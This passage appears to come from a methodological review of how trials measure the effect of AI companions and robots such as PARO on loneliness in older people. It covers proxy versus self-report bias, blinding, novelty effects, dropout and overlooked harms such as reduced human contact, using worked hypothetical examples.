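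The disagreement between proxy ratings and self-ratings varies from person to person, so adding 4 points to every proxy rating would not correct it. Engel and colleagues found an average agreement of 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When proxies gave their own opinion, the gap was 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia, 0.74 in moderate dementia and 1.28 in severe dementia, although the last figure comes from just four comparisons. Proxies therefore disagree most with the people whose own answers are hardest to trust, and it is unclear whose rating is more accurate.

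Proxy scores also depend on whether researchers ask proxies for their own opinion or ask them to answer as the person would. In one study that did both, people with dementia rated themselves at 34.7 on the QOL-AD. Carers rated them at 32.1 when answering as the person would and at 29.5 when giving their own opinion. If researchers changed the instructions partway through a trial, scores could improve by 2.6 points without any change in the participants.

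In the Chinese study, proxies overestimated loneliness, but this is partly due to the method. Niu and colleagues asked two informants about each person and used the lonelier of the two answers to each question. They describe the agreement between proxies and the people themselves as fair, with a coefficient of 0.447. However, this seems to be the reliability of an average of the self-rating and the proxy rating. The published standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.288 between the two, and the formula for the reliability of an average gives exactly the published figure:

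2 × 0.288 ÷ (1 + 0.288) ≈ 0.447

A researcher who has only the proxy rating should expect agreement of about 0.29, which is poor by the same paper's benchmarks.

Other studies have found better agreement on loneliness. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.61 between self-ratings and the combined ratings of several informants. On the three-item UCLA scale, people rated themselves as lonelier than their informants did, the reverse of the Chinese result. *I'm lonely, can't you tell?* (Luhmann, Bohn and colleagues, 2016) found moderate agreement between 463 young adults and their parents, friends and partners. According to The Psychologist, the researchers suggest that informants could also help when older people in care cannot report their own feelings. That may be true, but a parent is better placed to judge a child's loneliness than a care worker is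 to judge the loneliness of a resident they met recently.

### How a caregiver's hopes and relief can change a score

Caregivers under strain tend to give lower ratings. *Quality of life and factors affecting it in patients with Alzheimer's disease* reports lower proxy ratings when patients' behaviour distressed their caregivers. *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* reports that both relatives and paid carers gave lower ratings when their own lives were more stressful. An exhausted daughter may take a bleaker view of her mother's life, or she may be exhausted because her mother is doing badly. Engel and colleagues could not test the role of caregiver burden because too few studies had reported it.

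If strain lowers caregivers' ratings, anything that relieves a caregiver could raise them, even if the person with dementia feels no different. Suppose Clare buys an AI companion for her mother, Ruth, who has dementia and lives alone. Both rate Ruth's loneliness on the six-item UCLA scale, which runs from 6 to 24.

| Who rates Ruth's loneliness | Before | After eight weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
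| Clare | 16 | 11 | −5 |
| Ruth | 14 | 14 | 0 |

Clare chose the companion for her mother, Ruth, and talked her brother into sharing the cost, so she expects it to work. She remembers the evening Ruth laughed at its joke and blames a bad night for the morning Ruth shouted at it. This lowers her rating of Ruth's loneliness by 2 points. Ruth used to ring her six times a day to ask when she was coming, but now rings twice because she asks the companion instead. Clare is sleeping better and takes the drop in calls as a sign that Ruth is less lonely, which lowers her rating by another 2 points. Since all seems well, she visits on Sundays instead of three evenings a week. She no longer sees Ruth in the evenings, when Ruth is at her lowest, and her rating falls by a final point.

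A trial that asked only Clare would record a large improvement. Comparing her with daughters on a waiting list would not remove the error, because those daughters have no purchase to justify, still get six calls a day and still visit in the evenings. Ruth's rating could be wrong too. She may feel better than she did in March but not remember how she felt then. These two scores alone could not show whether the companion had helped.

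Caregivers can also be biased against the technology, for instance if a son thinks that giving his father a robot is an insult. But caregivers who join these studies often have a stake in their success. *Digital technology-based dyadic interventions in patients with mild cognitive impairment or dementia* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of digital programmes for people with cognitive impairment and their family caregivers, and 35 of the studies required both to take part. In such studies, the relative who knows the person best, and so is the obvious proxy, has spent weeks trying to make the programme work.

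### Why self-report does not solve the problem

Blinding means keeping people from knowing who received which intervention, so that their hopes cannot affect the results. Drug trials can do this by giving patients identical pills, but a woman with a talking robot in her kitchen knows she has one. When she rates her own loneliness, she is therefore an unblinded assessor.

None of the studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed had blinded assessment of outcomes. Under the review's checklist, studies earn credit for blinded assessors or linked records but not for self-report, so a study that relied on a loneliness questionnaire could not earn that credit, however carefully it was run.

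Murayama and Takase argue that the risk of expectation bias was lower in the Tokyo robot trial because participants filled in the questionnaires themselves, although the provider's staff handed them out. This would have spared participants from criticising the robot to someone's face, but it could not remove their own hopes that it would help. It probably helped more that the data analysts did not know which group was which, and that the recruitment flyers invited people to talk with a robot without emphasising loneliness. Even so, 20 questions about loneliness would have given participants a strong hint of what the trial was measuring.

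Estimates of the size of this bias vary widely. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which participants who knew which treatment they were getting exaggerated its benefit by 0.56 standard deviations. On the 20-item UCLA scale, with a standard deviation of 10, that would be 5.6 points, well above the 3.1-point difference in Tokyo.

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found much less bias. They compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments, using 142 meta-analyses. In the 18 that compared trials with and without blinded patients on patient-reported outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.91, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 1.34. A ratio below 1 means that unblinded trials found larger benefits. The usual conversion to standard deviations is:

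ln(0.91) × √3 ÷ π ≈ −0.05

This is an exaggeration of only 0.05 standard deviations, and the interval runs from an exaggeration of 0.27 to an underestimate of 0.16. The bias may be negligible on average, but it could be 2.7 points on the UCLA scale, which would account for most of the Tokyo result. Moustgaard and colleagues also warn that blinded and unblinded trials may differ in other ways, and recommend that researchers keep blinding.

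For outside assessors, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, concluded from 47 studies that a lack of blinding probably exaggerates benefits modestly. The best comparison comes from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors rated the same outcome. On subjective scales, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by about 0.2 standard deviations. None of these figures comes from trials of AI companions, so subtracting one from a companion trial's result would give a falsely precise estimate. But when the measured effect is only about 0.3 standard deviations, bias could plausibly account for much of it.

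### PARO on film and in staff ratings

A large trial of PARO, the robotic seal, shows that results can depend heavily on who reports the outcome. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, randomly assigned 28 Australian care facilities, with 415 residents who had dementia, to one of three groups. In nine facilities, residents had 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. In ten, they had the same sessions with a "plush toy", a PARO with its robotic features disabled. The other nine facilities continued with usual care.

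The researchers measured agitation in two ways. Research assistants filmed residents for 30 minutes at a time, and coders recorded how long each resident showed agitation, pleasure and other behaviour. In the PARO and toy groups, the film covered the 15 minutes before a session and the 15-minute session. Care staff also completed the short form of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, a 14-item questionnaire about how often residents had been agitated over the previous two weeks. In this table, positive numbers mean that agitation fell more in the group named first.

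| Comparison | Coded from video (95% confidence interval) | Rated by staff (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| PARO and usual care | 3.33 (0.86 to 5.79) | 1.89 (−2.02 to 5.81) |
| PARO and plush toy | 1.28 (−1.66 to 4.21) | 0.99 (−3.78 to 5.76) |
| Plush toy and usual care | 2.05 (−0.48 to 4.57) | 0.90 (−4.11 to 5.92) |

PARO reduced agitation significantly more than usual care when agitation was measured from video, but the difference was not significant in staff ratings. All three staff estimates were still in the same direction as the video results. The staff estimate for PARO against usual care is about 0.19 of the standard deviation of starting scores, while the published effect size for the video is 0.12. The staff ratings are too imprecise to confirm the benefit or rule it out.

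One reason is that many staff left the questionnaire blank or incomplete. The published average changes cover 209 residents, compared with 407 for the video. Moyle and colleagues filled the gaps with each resident's last available rating, which they say may have hidden a difference. The two methods also covered very different periods. A resident spent at most 90 minutes with PARO in the two weeks that staff were rating, so she could have been calmer in every session without shouting noticeably less often at night.

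The video results have weaknesses too. Each research assistant worked with only one group to keep them from knowing what the others were doing, but anyone who watches a resident stroke a robotic seal can guess which result the researchers hope for. Because each group had different coders, a difference between coders could also look like a difference between groups. The very high agreement between coders (a kappa of 0.95) makes this less likely, but coders who share the same hopes can agree perfectly and all be wrong. The staff also knew which object their residents had, but they did not report a significant benefit, so there is little sign that they were overoptimistic.

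Video was most useful for outcomes that staff could hardly have rated from memory. Residents looked at PARO much more than at the plush toy (effect size 0.61) and talked somewhat more (0.29). They also showed more pleasure with PARO than in usual care, but not significantly more than with the toy. None of these outcomes measures loneliness, because a resident may enjoy PARO and still feel lonely.

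The choice between the two methods also affects later reviews. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* used the staff ratings from this trial and found a non-significant pooled effect of PARO on agitation (0.32, interval −0.07 to 0.71). The video data would have given the review a significant trial result from the same residents. The review counts 271 people from the PARO and usual-care groups, although the published average changes in staff ratings cover only 139 of them.

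Sensors offer a third kind of evidence. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* describes related research by Moyle's team in which residents wore armbands. Step counts fell more, both by day and by night, in what was apparently the PARO group. People's hopes for the robot are unlikely to bias a step count, but fewer steps could mean either less restless pacing or more time sitting with the robotic seal.

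### Better ways to collect reports

An interviewer who doesn't know who has a companion is worth the extra cost, especially for scales that require judgement. Participants may reveal their group by mentioning the device, so interviewers can ask them at the start not to, then guess each person's group at the end. If they guess correctly in 45 of 60 interviews, when chance would give about 30, the blinding has probably failed. They could also guess well because the companion had visibly helped, so researchers should ask what each guess was based on. Even if the blinding works, participants still know whether they received a companion when they answer the questions.

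Researchers can film only the person's face, remove the sound and shuffle the clips so that coders don't know whether they are watching the first week or the tenth. This makes coders' expectations less likely to affect their ratings. But removing the sound also removes what the person says, which may be the best clue to her feelings, and a camera in someone's home may change how she behaves.

Brief repeated prompts reduce the reliance on memory. For example, a participant might answer "How lonely do you feel right now?" on a phone or watch four times a day for a week, using a scale from 0 to 10. If her answers vary from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 2, a single answer could easily be 2 points away from her usual level. The average of 28 independent answers would have a standard error of 2 ÷ √28, or about 0.38. Answers from the same week tend to resemble each other, however.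 If any two had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.73, still much smaller than the 2 points for a single answer.

People with dementia may find it easier to answer a question about the present than one about the past fortnight, particularly if they can point to a picture. One PARO protocol, *Use of a Therapeutic, Socially Assistive Pet Robot (PARO) in Improving Mood*, uses a simplified face scale for mood. But frequent prompts are tiresome, and some people may dwell on their loneliness if they get repeated prompts about it on a watch. Missing answers can also mislead. Suppose a woman answers 20 of the 28 prompts, with an average score of 4, but ignores the other eight because she is in bed feeling miserable and would have scored 7. Her recorded average is 4, while her true average is about 4.9. And since she knows whether she has a companion, her expectations can still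 affect the answers she gives.

Collecting both self-reports and proxy reports is useful if researchers decide in advance which is the main outcome. Otherwise they can choose whichever improved. The same proxy should rate each participant throughout, because relatives and paid carers can give similar ratings on average while disagreeing about individuals. Clare's reports would be better evidence if researchers asked her what she had seen, such as how often Ruth rang or cried, and asked Ruth about her own feelings. They should also measure Clare's strain. If her rating of Ruth improved only as her strain fell, that would be a reason for caution but not proof of bias, since her strain might have fallen because Ruth was happier and easier to look after.

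Conversation transcripts contain details that questionnaires don't cover. A user might mention that her sister hasn't rung since Easter or that she dreads Sundays. Researchers could count such remarks over several months, by hand or with a language model whose coding they had checked against human readers. However, people on a waiting list have no conversations with a companion to compare. Remarks about loneliness might also become rarer because the companion changes the subject whenever they come up. Recording the same short monthly interview with everyone in the trial would give researchers comparable transcripts and far fewer private conversations to read.

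### When the companion asks the questions

An AI companion could also administer the questionnaire. It is in the house every day, costs almost nothing per interview and can read questions aloud to someone who can't hold a pen or see the page. It could ask at quiet moments and repeat a question as often as necessary. Some people might admit to a machine what they would hide from a daughter to avoid worrying her.

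Users may answer less candidly when the companion itself asks whether it has helped. A user who is fond of her companion may not want to tell it that she is still lonely, and one who thinks she could lose the device if she gives a poor answer has a reason to sound cheerful. A system that improvises its wording may make things worse. "You haven't been lonely this week, have you?" is more likely to prompt a denial than "How often did you feel lonely?", and a software update could change the wording halfway through a trial.

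Speech recognition can also introduce errors: a system that misses one word can turn "not lonely" into "lonely". These errors would not necessarily cancel out, because people whose speech deteriorates during a trial would be misheard more often at the end than at the beginning. Having the system repeat each answer and ask the user to confirm it would catch some errors, provided the user could follow the exchange.

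If the companion group answers by talking to the companion while the control group fills in paper forms, any difference in their scores could partly reflect how they were asked. It is safer for both groups to answer the same fixed questions on a plain device with a neutral voice. Researchers who still want the companion to ask the questions could test whether this changes the answers. They would randomly assign half the companion users to answer the companion first and the other half to answer the plain device first, then have everyone switch a few days later. If the same people averaged 41 on the UCLA scale when the companion asked and 44 when the plain device did, the 3-point gap would be about as large as the whole effect in Tokyo.

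## Novelty and the timing of measurement

A woman who answers a loneliness questionnaire ten days after her AI companion arrives may score quite differently six months later, even with the same interviewer and questions. In the first fortnight, she shows the device to the neighbours, quizzes it on football and history, and has something new to tell her daughter. After six months, she may talk to it every evening or have stopped using it.

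### Newness, hope and help

A novelty effect is a response to something's newness that fades with familiarity. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) describes this newness as existing "in the eyes of the adopter", so it depends on the user as well as the device. Someone who has talked to Alexa for years may find little novelty in a newer model.

Expectation, the belief that something will help, can improve scores even when the device is familiar, and it may end in disappointment instead of fading. Attention from researchers, such as visits and phone calls, ends with the study, however familiar the companion has become. Help with learning the device also provides company, and a nephew who spends an afternoon teaching his aunt to use it may do more for her loneliness than the device does.

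All of these influences tend to be strongest in the first weeks, so a benefit may shrink for reasons other than fading novelty. A user whose weekly technician visits end in week five, for example, may be lonelier in week six because she misses the technician.

Neef and Richert (2025), in *Likable or Intelligent?*, kept some of these influences steady. They let 23 older Germans choose either Pepper, a humanoid robot, or Charlotte, a cartoon-like character, to ask them daily questions about their health for eight weeks. The researchers offered technical support throughout and interviewed participants every two weeks. Participants used the systems on 22 to 56 days. On a scale from 1 to 5, Pepper's average likability rating fell from 4.51 to 4.33 and Charlotte's from 4.22 to 4.02. Every other average rating also fell.

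Neef and Richert suggest that the novelty wore off. Disappointed expectations would explain the declines equally well, but a loss of attention is a poor explanation because the support continued. None of the declines was statistically significant. Likability also doesn't measure loneliness, since someone can find a robot less charming than before and still be glad of it at night.

### One companion on four dates

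Suppose a companion has a lasting benefit of 1 point on the 20-item UCLA scale, plus a novelty benefit that starts at 4 points and halves every three weeks. After t weeks, the total is:

benefit = 1 + 4 × 0.5^(t ÷ 3)

Suppose also that 2 points is the smallest change that matters to people. The last column of the table shows how many people a trial would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, if scores have a standard deviation of 10.

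| Week | Lasting benefit | Novelty benefit | Total | What a trial would conclude | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | The companion clearly helps | about 127 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | The companion helps enough to matter | about 235 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | The benefit is too small to matter | about 1,000 |
| 26 | 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | The benefit is too small to matter | about 1,540 |

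A randomised waiting list would not correct the early results for novelty, because only the companion group has something new. Later results could also mislead. With 235 people per group, a trial would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the 1-point benefit remaining at week 26. It would probably report a significant effect at week 4 and none at week 26, and readers might wrongly conclude that the benefit had vanished.

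The novelty benefit is still real, with an average improvement of about 1.7 points over the whole 26 weeks. The early relief might suit someone who has just moved into a care home, but it is a poor reason to pay for a companion for years.

The three-week figure is invented, and nobody can tell how long a trial should be without knowing the real one. Neef and Richert chose eight weeks to reduce the effect of novelty, and *Between Fear and Trust* (2022) left a robot called Gymmy in older people's homes for six weeks for the same reason. If the effect halves every three weeks, 16% of it remains after eight weeks and 25% after six. If it halves every six weeks, 40% and 50% remain.

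The interventions that Satake and colleagues reviewed lasted from three brief sessions to four months. In the invented example, the measured benefit would be more than 4 points after one week and about 1.1 after four months. Pooling such results averages over different stages of novelty as well as different devices. Most of the studies earned credit on the review's quality checklist for a follow-up long enough for outcomes to occur, but such a follow-up may still end before a benefit fades.

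Satake and colleagues also found a larger within-group improvement in loneliness with robots (0.48 standard deviations) than with other systems (0.27). Robots might help more because they have a physical body, or because they are more novel than a loudspeaker. But the robot estimate pools only four studies and has a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.94, so the difference may be due to chance. Novelty could also have affected the Tokyo trial, which measured loneliness after four weeks. Its 3.1-point difference could have lasted for years or halved within months.

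### Whether people keep talking

Interest does not always fall within a month. In *A Pilot Study on Using an Intelligent Life-like Robot as a Companion* (2017), older people with dementia and depression averaged 198 exchanges a day with a robot called Ryan, and the average did not decline over four weeks. The sample was tiny, with only five people contributing data by the last four days, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will lose interest in every companion. A companion might stay new for longer to people who forget their earlier conversations with it.

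*MindTalker* (Xygkou, Ang and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that. The researchers tested a voice app based on the language model GPT-4 with eight people, seven with early-stage dementia and one with memory problems but no diagnosis. Users uploaded at least 20 photographs, and the app asked them about the memories behind them. After about a month, one man with Alzheimer's disease said he found the app "rather repetitive as it kept asking the same questions".

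Participants had MindTalker for a month but spent little time talking to it. Total use per participant ranged from 37 to 270 minutes, with a median of just under an hour, or about two minutes a day. Two people accounted for more than half of all the minutes. If novelty wears off with hours of use rather than weeks, most participants may still have been getting to know the app when the researchers interviewed them. Carers helped participants keep a routine, so some of the use reflects the carers' encouragement.

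Xygkou and colleagues report that participants valued the novelty of the AI but wanted deeper and more consistent conversation. They collected questionnaires before and after the month but left the results for a separate paper, so the interviews cannot show whether anyone became less lonely.

A total for the whole study can hide a decline. In Shade's 12-week trial, people with personalised Alexa routines started an average of 127 of a possible 168 routines. They could have started about three-quarters of them throughout, which would suggest a habit. The same average could also come from starting all 56 in the first four weeks, 43 in the next four and 28 in the last, which would suggest that the novelty was wearing off.

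The type of use may also matter. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) describes a home robot for families with children. Use generally fell as the novelty wore off, but families kept up the core activities better than extras such as jokes and dances. Older people may behave differently, but a trial of an AI companion could easily record weekly use in the same way, separating conversation from jokes and medication reminders.

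### Benefits that arrive late

A short trial can also miss a benefit that takes time to develop. A second hypothetical companion has no benefit at first, but every eight weeks its benefit closes half of the remaining gap to 3 points. After four weeks, its benefit is 0.9 points, compared with 2.6 for the first companion, so a care service choosing between them then would buy the first. After 26 weeks, however, the second companion's benefit is 2.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the first.

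There are good reasons to expect any benefit to take time to appear. A user has to learn what the companion can do and how to interrupt it. A system that stores earlier conversations has few to use in the first week, but by the third month it can ask a user about her sister's hip operation. If it persuades her to join a choir, she may need a year to make a friend there.

One MindTalker user was angry at first because he felt the AI wasn't listening. He later said that it was "learning very quickly" and that the conversations were becoming more personal. A questionnaire in his first week would have measured his opinion when he was most annoyed. He and the woman who used the app most were among its most enthusiastic users. Practice may have made them like it, or they may have kept using it because they liked it.

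Outcomes can also change at different times. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* describes a study in which loneliness fell after a short period with a social chatbot and social anxiety fell later. A trial that stopped at the first measurement would have missed the fall in social anxiety. The study had no randomised comparison group, so it is weak evidence that the chatbot caused either change.

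### Who is left at the end

Longer trials lose more people, and those who dislike the companion have the most reason to leave. Suppose 100 people receive a companion. Sixty like it and become 3 points less lonely, while 40 dislike it and do not change. The average improvement is 1.8 points. If 30 of the 40 then return the device and skip the final questionnaire, the average among the remaining 70 is 2.6 points, although nobody's loneliness has changed since the first measurement. Dropout could therefore completely hide a fading novelty effect.

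Dropout was low in the Tokyo robot trial, but it still matters. Murayama and Takase report that, of the 36 people who received the robot immediately, two left the study, one by choice and one because of a hearing problem. If both had become 10 points lonelier, the average improvement in that group would have been 2.9 points instead of 3.7. Many people in their eighties have hearing problems, and a talking robot may be of little use to them.

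The best remedy is to keep asking people about their loneliness after they have returned the device, and to analyse them in the group they were assigned to. Researchers should also record why people leave, since a woman who gives up her companion because she has moved in with her son is a different case from one who does so because it frightened her.

### When the companion changes during the trial

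A trial that runs long enough for the novelty to wear off is more likely to include a software update. An update can make a familiar companion feel new again, improve it or make it worse. Care residents talked for far longer after the upgrade to GPT-3.5, but moving a robot to GPT-4o barely changed ratings of companionship. Researchers therefore can't assume in advance whether an update will affect a trial's results.

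If half the participants finish before a software update and benefit by 1 point, and the other half finish after it and benefit by 3, the trial's average benefit will be 2 points, which is not the effect of either version. A waiting-list comparison group does not solve this problem, because its members do not use the software.

Researchers could freeze the software for the length of the trial, provided that the supplier keeps the old model running, but after two years they may have strong evidence about a product that is no longer sold. A more practical approach is to record the version used in each conversation and, where the supplier agrees, randomise the date on which each participant gets the update. This would also allow a small experiment on whether the new version is better.

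### Follow-up in earlier digital programmes

Digital programmes against loneliness have a longer record than companions based on language models. *Tackling social disconnection* (Hansen, Nes and colleagues, 2024) is an umbrella review of 29 systematic reviews of randomised trials. Only two of the reviews of digital programmes, with eight trials between them, looked at long-term effects, and they found no evidence of an effect at any point up to a year.

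The table gives the results that Hansen and colleagues report by time. The effects are in standard deviations, and a minus sign normally means less loneliness than in the comparison group.

| Type of programme | Time | Trials | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social activities online, older adults | 3 months | 3 | 0.02 (−0.36 to 0.40) |
| | 4 months | 2 | −1.11 (−2.60 to 0.38) |
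| | 6 months | 2 | −0.11 (−0.54 to 0.32) |
| Remote programmes, age 65 or over | Under 3 months | Not given | −0.33 (−0.52 to −0.14) |
| | 3–6 months | Not given | −0.32 (−0.57 to −0.07) |
| | Over 6 months | Not given | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.76) |
| All types, all ages | Up to 4 weeks | 54 | −0.47 (−0.61 to −0.33) |
| | 5–26 weeks | 18 | −0.49 (−0.76 to −0.23) |

Each row for online social activities combines only two or three trials, and the intervals are too wide to show any pattern over time, even though the estimates suggest a large benefit at four months and none by six. The programmes lasted from three to 12 months, so some people were probably still taking part when they answered.

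Hansen and colleagues conclude that remote programmes, such as telephone support and video calls, work for up to six months but not longer. The last figure for these programmes, 0.37, is hard to interpret. If its sign is read like the others, people ended up lonelier than the comparison group. But the review prints some benefits from other sources with a plus sign, including one of 0.43 for psychological treatment. If 0.37 is also a benefit, it is slightly larger than the earlier ones but too imprecise to be statistically significant. Either way, it does not establish that the benefit stops at six months.

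Across all types of programme, short-term and longer-term effects were similar, which is more encouraging, but only 18 trials contributed to the longer-term estimate. Researchers may be more likely to follow up with participants when the first result was good.

*The Long-Lasting Effect of Multidisciplinary Interventions for Emotional and Social Loneliness* (Zaharia, Ibáñez-del Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports positive long-term results for 16 of the interventions in its 30 studies. Loneliness was still lower two months after a virtual-reality programme and 24 months after internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy. In many of the 30 studies, however, the waiting-list group later received the intervention, so late follow-ups had no comparison group. Therapy also teaches skills that people can use after it ends, while an AI companion may provide no comparable lasting benefit. Most of the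 programmes in both reviews also put people in touch with other people.

### Longer studies of chatbot users

Li and colleagues describe large and longer-term studies of conversational companions as rare but growing in number. The longest one with clear numbers is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), which surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Increased use also predicted more emotional isolation in the following survey.

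The second finding depends on a single question about isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict a significant decline. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. People chose how much to use a chatbot, so a worsening situation could have led first to more use and then to more isolation.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of 2,149 participants with an average age of 40, of whom 979 (46%) completed all four surveys. Between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time, for purposes that included advice on life decisions. The researchers allowed for major events such as moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent. In a study of people in their eighties, the important events would be the death of a husband, a fall or the loss of hearing.

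Average social use did not change significantly over the year, which suggests that chatbots were not just a passing craze in this group. But surveys four months apart cannot detect a novelty effect that fades in three weeks, and many participants had probably used chatbots before the first survey. The study is more informative about ordinary use after the novelty has worn off. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn warns that feeling good straight after a chat does not show that chatbots are good for people in the long term. According to the article, nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

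Two randomised experiments were shorter, at four weeks each. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to different ways of using a chatbot, including text and two kinds of voice. The assigned mode made no significant overall difference. Omidi and colleagues report that people who chose to use the chatbot for longer each day were slightly lonelier and socialised slightly less. The random assignment provides good evidence about the modes, but the result for heavy users has the same weakness as other studies of voluntary use.

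Fortune (2026) describes a much larger experiment with 12,365 French adults. For 28 days, half of them held personal conversations with chatbots while the rest lived as normal, and the chatbot group ended up lonelier. Novelty should have favoured the chatbots over such a short period, so it cannot easily explain this result. But being assigned to confide in a machine every day may feel like a chore, and it differs from using a companion that a housebound person has chosen.

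Studies of older people suggest that these findings may not apply to them directly. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* followed 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 to 98 through four rounds of interviews over about ten years. More frequent social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness later (a standardised coefficient of −0.07), and loneliness did not predict later use. Both results differ from those of Folk and Dunn, but these people were mostly contacting other humans. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* examined AI use in Guangzhou, China. People who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections, but users who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. Because the researchers questioned everyone only once, they could not tell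 whether the AI use or the loneliness came first.

### Separating novelty from benefit

One solution is to give the comparison group something equally new. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tried this with word games in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, surveying participants four times. This appears to be the 21-day trial in which the games were more habit-forming than the companion. For an older person, a talking robot is probably much more exciting than a word game, so a better match might be the same robot with music and quizzes but no open conversation. Researchers could ask both groups each month how new their device still feels, to check that the novelty fades at a similar rate.

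Repeated measurement is useful with any comparison group. If researchers measured both groups at weeks 2, 4, 8, 12 and 26, the benefit of the companion in the table would fall steeply at first and then level off. Detecting the 2.5-point fall between weeks 2 and 26 would take about 150 people per group, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between scores at those weeks, whereas detecting the lasting benefit from a single comparison at week 26 would take 1,540. A trial might therefore show convincingly that novelty had faded without showing whether any benefit remained.

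In a randomised withdrawal trial, everyone has the companion for, say, 12 weeks, and then half, chosen at random, give it up. If the groups are equally lonely at week 26, the companion was probably no longer reducing loneliness much. A difference is harder to interpret, because some users find losing a companion distressing. Suppose that, compared with never having had a companion, keeping one makes people 1 point less lonely and losing one makes them 2 points lonelier. The groups would then differ by 3 points, three times the companion's actual benefit. A third group that never had a companion would reveal the error. The design also leaves out anyone who quit in the first 12 weeks, so its results describe only people who kept using the companion.

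Follow-up after removal tests whether a benefit lasts once the intervention ends. This suits an arts programme, which is supposed to leave people with skills, memories or friends, and Zhuo and colleagues' finding that gains partly persisted three months after the sessions ended is useful for that reason. A companion may be more like a pair of glasses, which help only while they are worn. If loneliness returns when the device is removed, the companion may still have helped while the person had it. The fairest test of a companion meant for permanent use is to measure loneliness after six months or a year, with the device still in the home, and compare it with loneliness among people who never received one.

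## Harms and lost human contact that the usual endpoints miss

The music sessions in the danceSing Care trial lasted about 20 minutes and took place around a screen in a shared lounge. Such a programme can do harm, for instance if someone falls while dancing or a song revives a painful memory. But it is unlikely to replace a resident's visitors, and few residents would believe that the screen cared about them. Researchers running arts trials have therefore had little reason to measure dependence, lost human contact or mistaken beliefs about who is providing the company.

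An AI companion is available at any hour, may present itself as a friend, and depends on a firm that can change it or shut it down. A user might stop ringing her sister because she has already talked about her day with the companion. She might believe that it worries about her, follow its bad advice about her medication, or grieve when the service ends. Any of these could happen while her loneliness score improved, so a companion trial has to measure them separately.

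### An average can improve while some users get worse

Suppose ten people use a companion for three months. The table shows how their scores change on the 20-item UCLA scale, where a minus sign means less loneliness, and how many calls and visits they have each week.

| Users | Change in loneliness | Calls and visits before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five who are housebound | −6 | 2 | 2 |
| Three who feel better but see people less | −4 | 8 | 4 |
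| Two who feel worse and see people less | +7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average of all ten | −2.8 | 5 | 3 |

The average improvement is close to the 3.1-point difference in the Tokyo robot trial. But two people became lonelier, and five lost half their human contact.

Satake and colleagues report that no study in their review showed worsening, but this refers to each study's average. The pooled improvement in loneliness was 0.35 times the standard deviation of the changes in people's scores. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 36% of users would have ended with a worse score than they started with. In the study with the smallest improvement, 0.02, about half would have.

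Much of that worsening would be measurement error, and some people would have become lonelier even without a companion. Researchers therefore need to compare the share of people who get much worse in each group. If 10% got much worse with a companion and 5% did on a waiting list, the companion would be harming about one user in 20 on balance. A trial would need about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Small trials are even less able to detect rare harms. If none of 18 users, the median number in the review, came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 15%.

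None of the 17 studies used a validated measure of isolation, so the review cannot show whether users saw fewer people. The Tokyo trial found almost no difference in contacts, but its confidence interval included a loss of 7.6 contacts a month, about a fifth of the total.

### Older people who use AI for company

Some of the most relevant evidence on human ties comes from *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey published in November 2026. It covers 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, recruited through six community health centres and the neighbourhoods they served. Users were people who, in the previous three months, had talked to an AI system for company, to share experiences or feelings, or for reassurance. The nonusers included people who used AI only for practical tasks. Most of the 168 users (39.3% of the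 sample) used the chatbot Doubao.

The researchers measured loneliness with the three-item UCLA scale, scored from 3 to 9, and human ties with the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, scored from 0 to 30. The Lubben score is based on how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with, can confide in and can call on for help. The table gives average loneliness adjusted for age, education, health, recent bereavement and other differences. The three Lubben scores are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile.

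| Lubben score | Nonusers' loneliness | Users' loneliness | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 (−1.93 to −1.29) |
| 16 | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 (−1.43 to −0.86) |
| 20 | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 (−1.04 to −0.31) |

Users were less lonely than nonusers at all three levels of social ties, and the gap was widest among people with the fewest ties. This may be because a companion matters most to someone who has nobody else to talk to, or because people with many ties were less lonely to begin with, which left less room for a difference. Some of the gap could also come from users counting the machine when they answer the question about lacking companionship.

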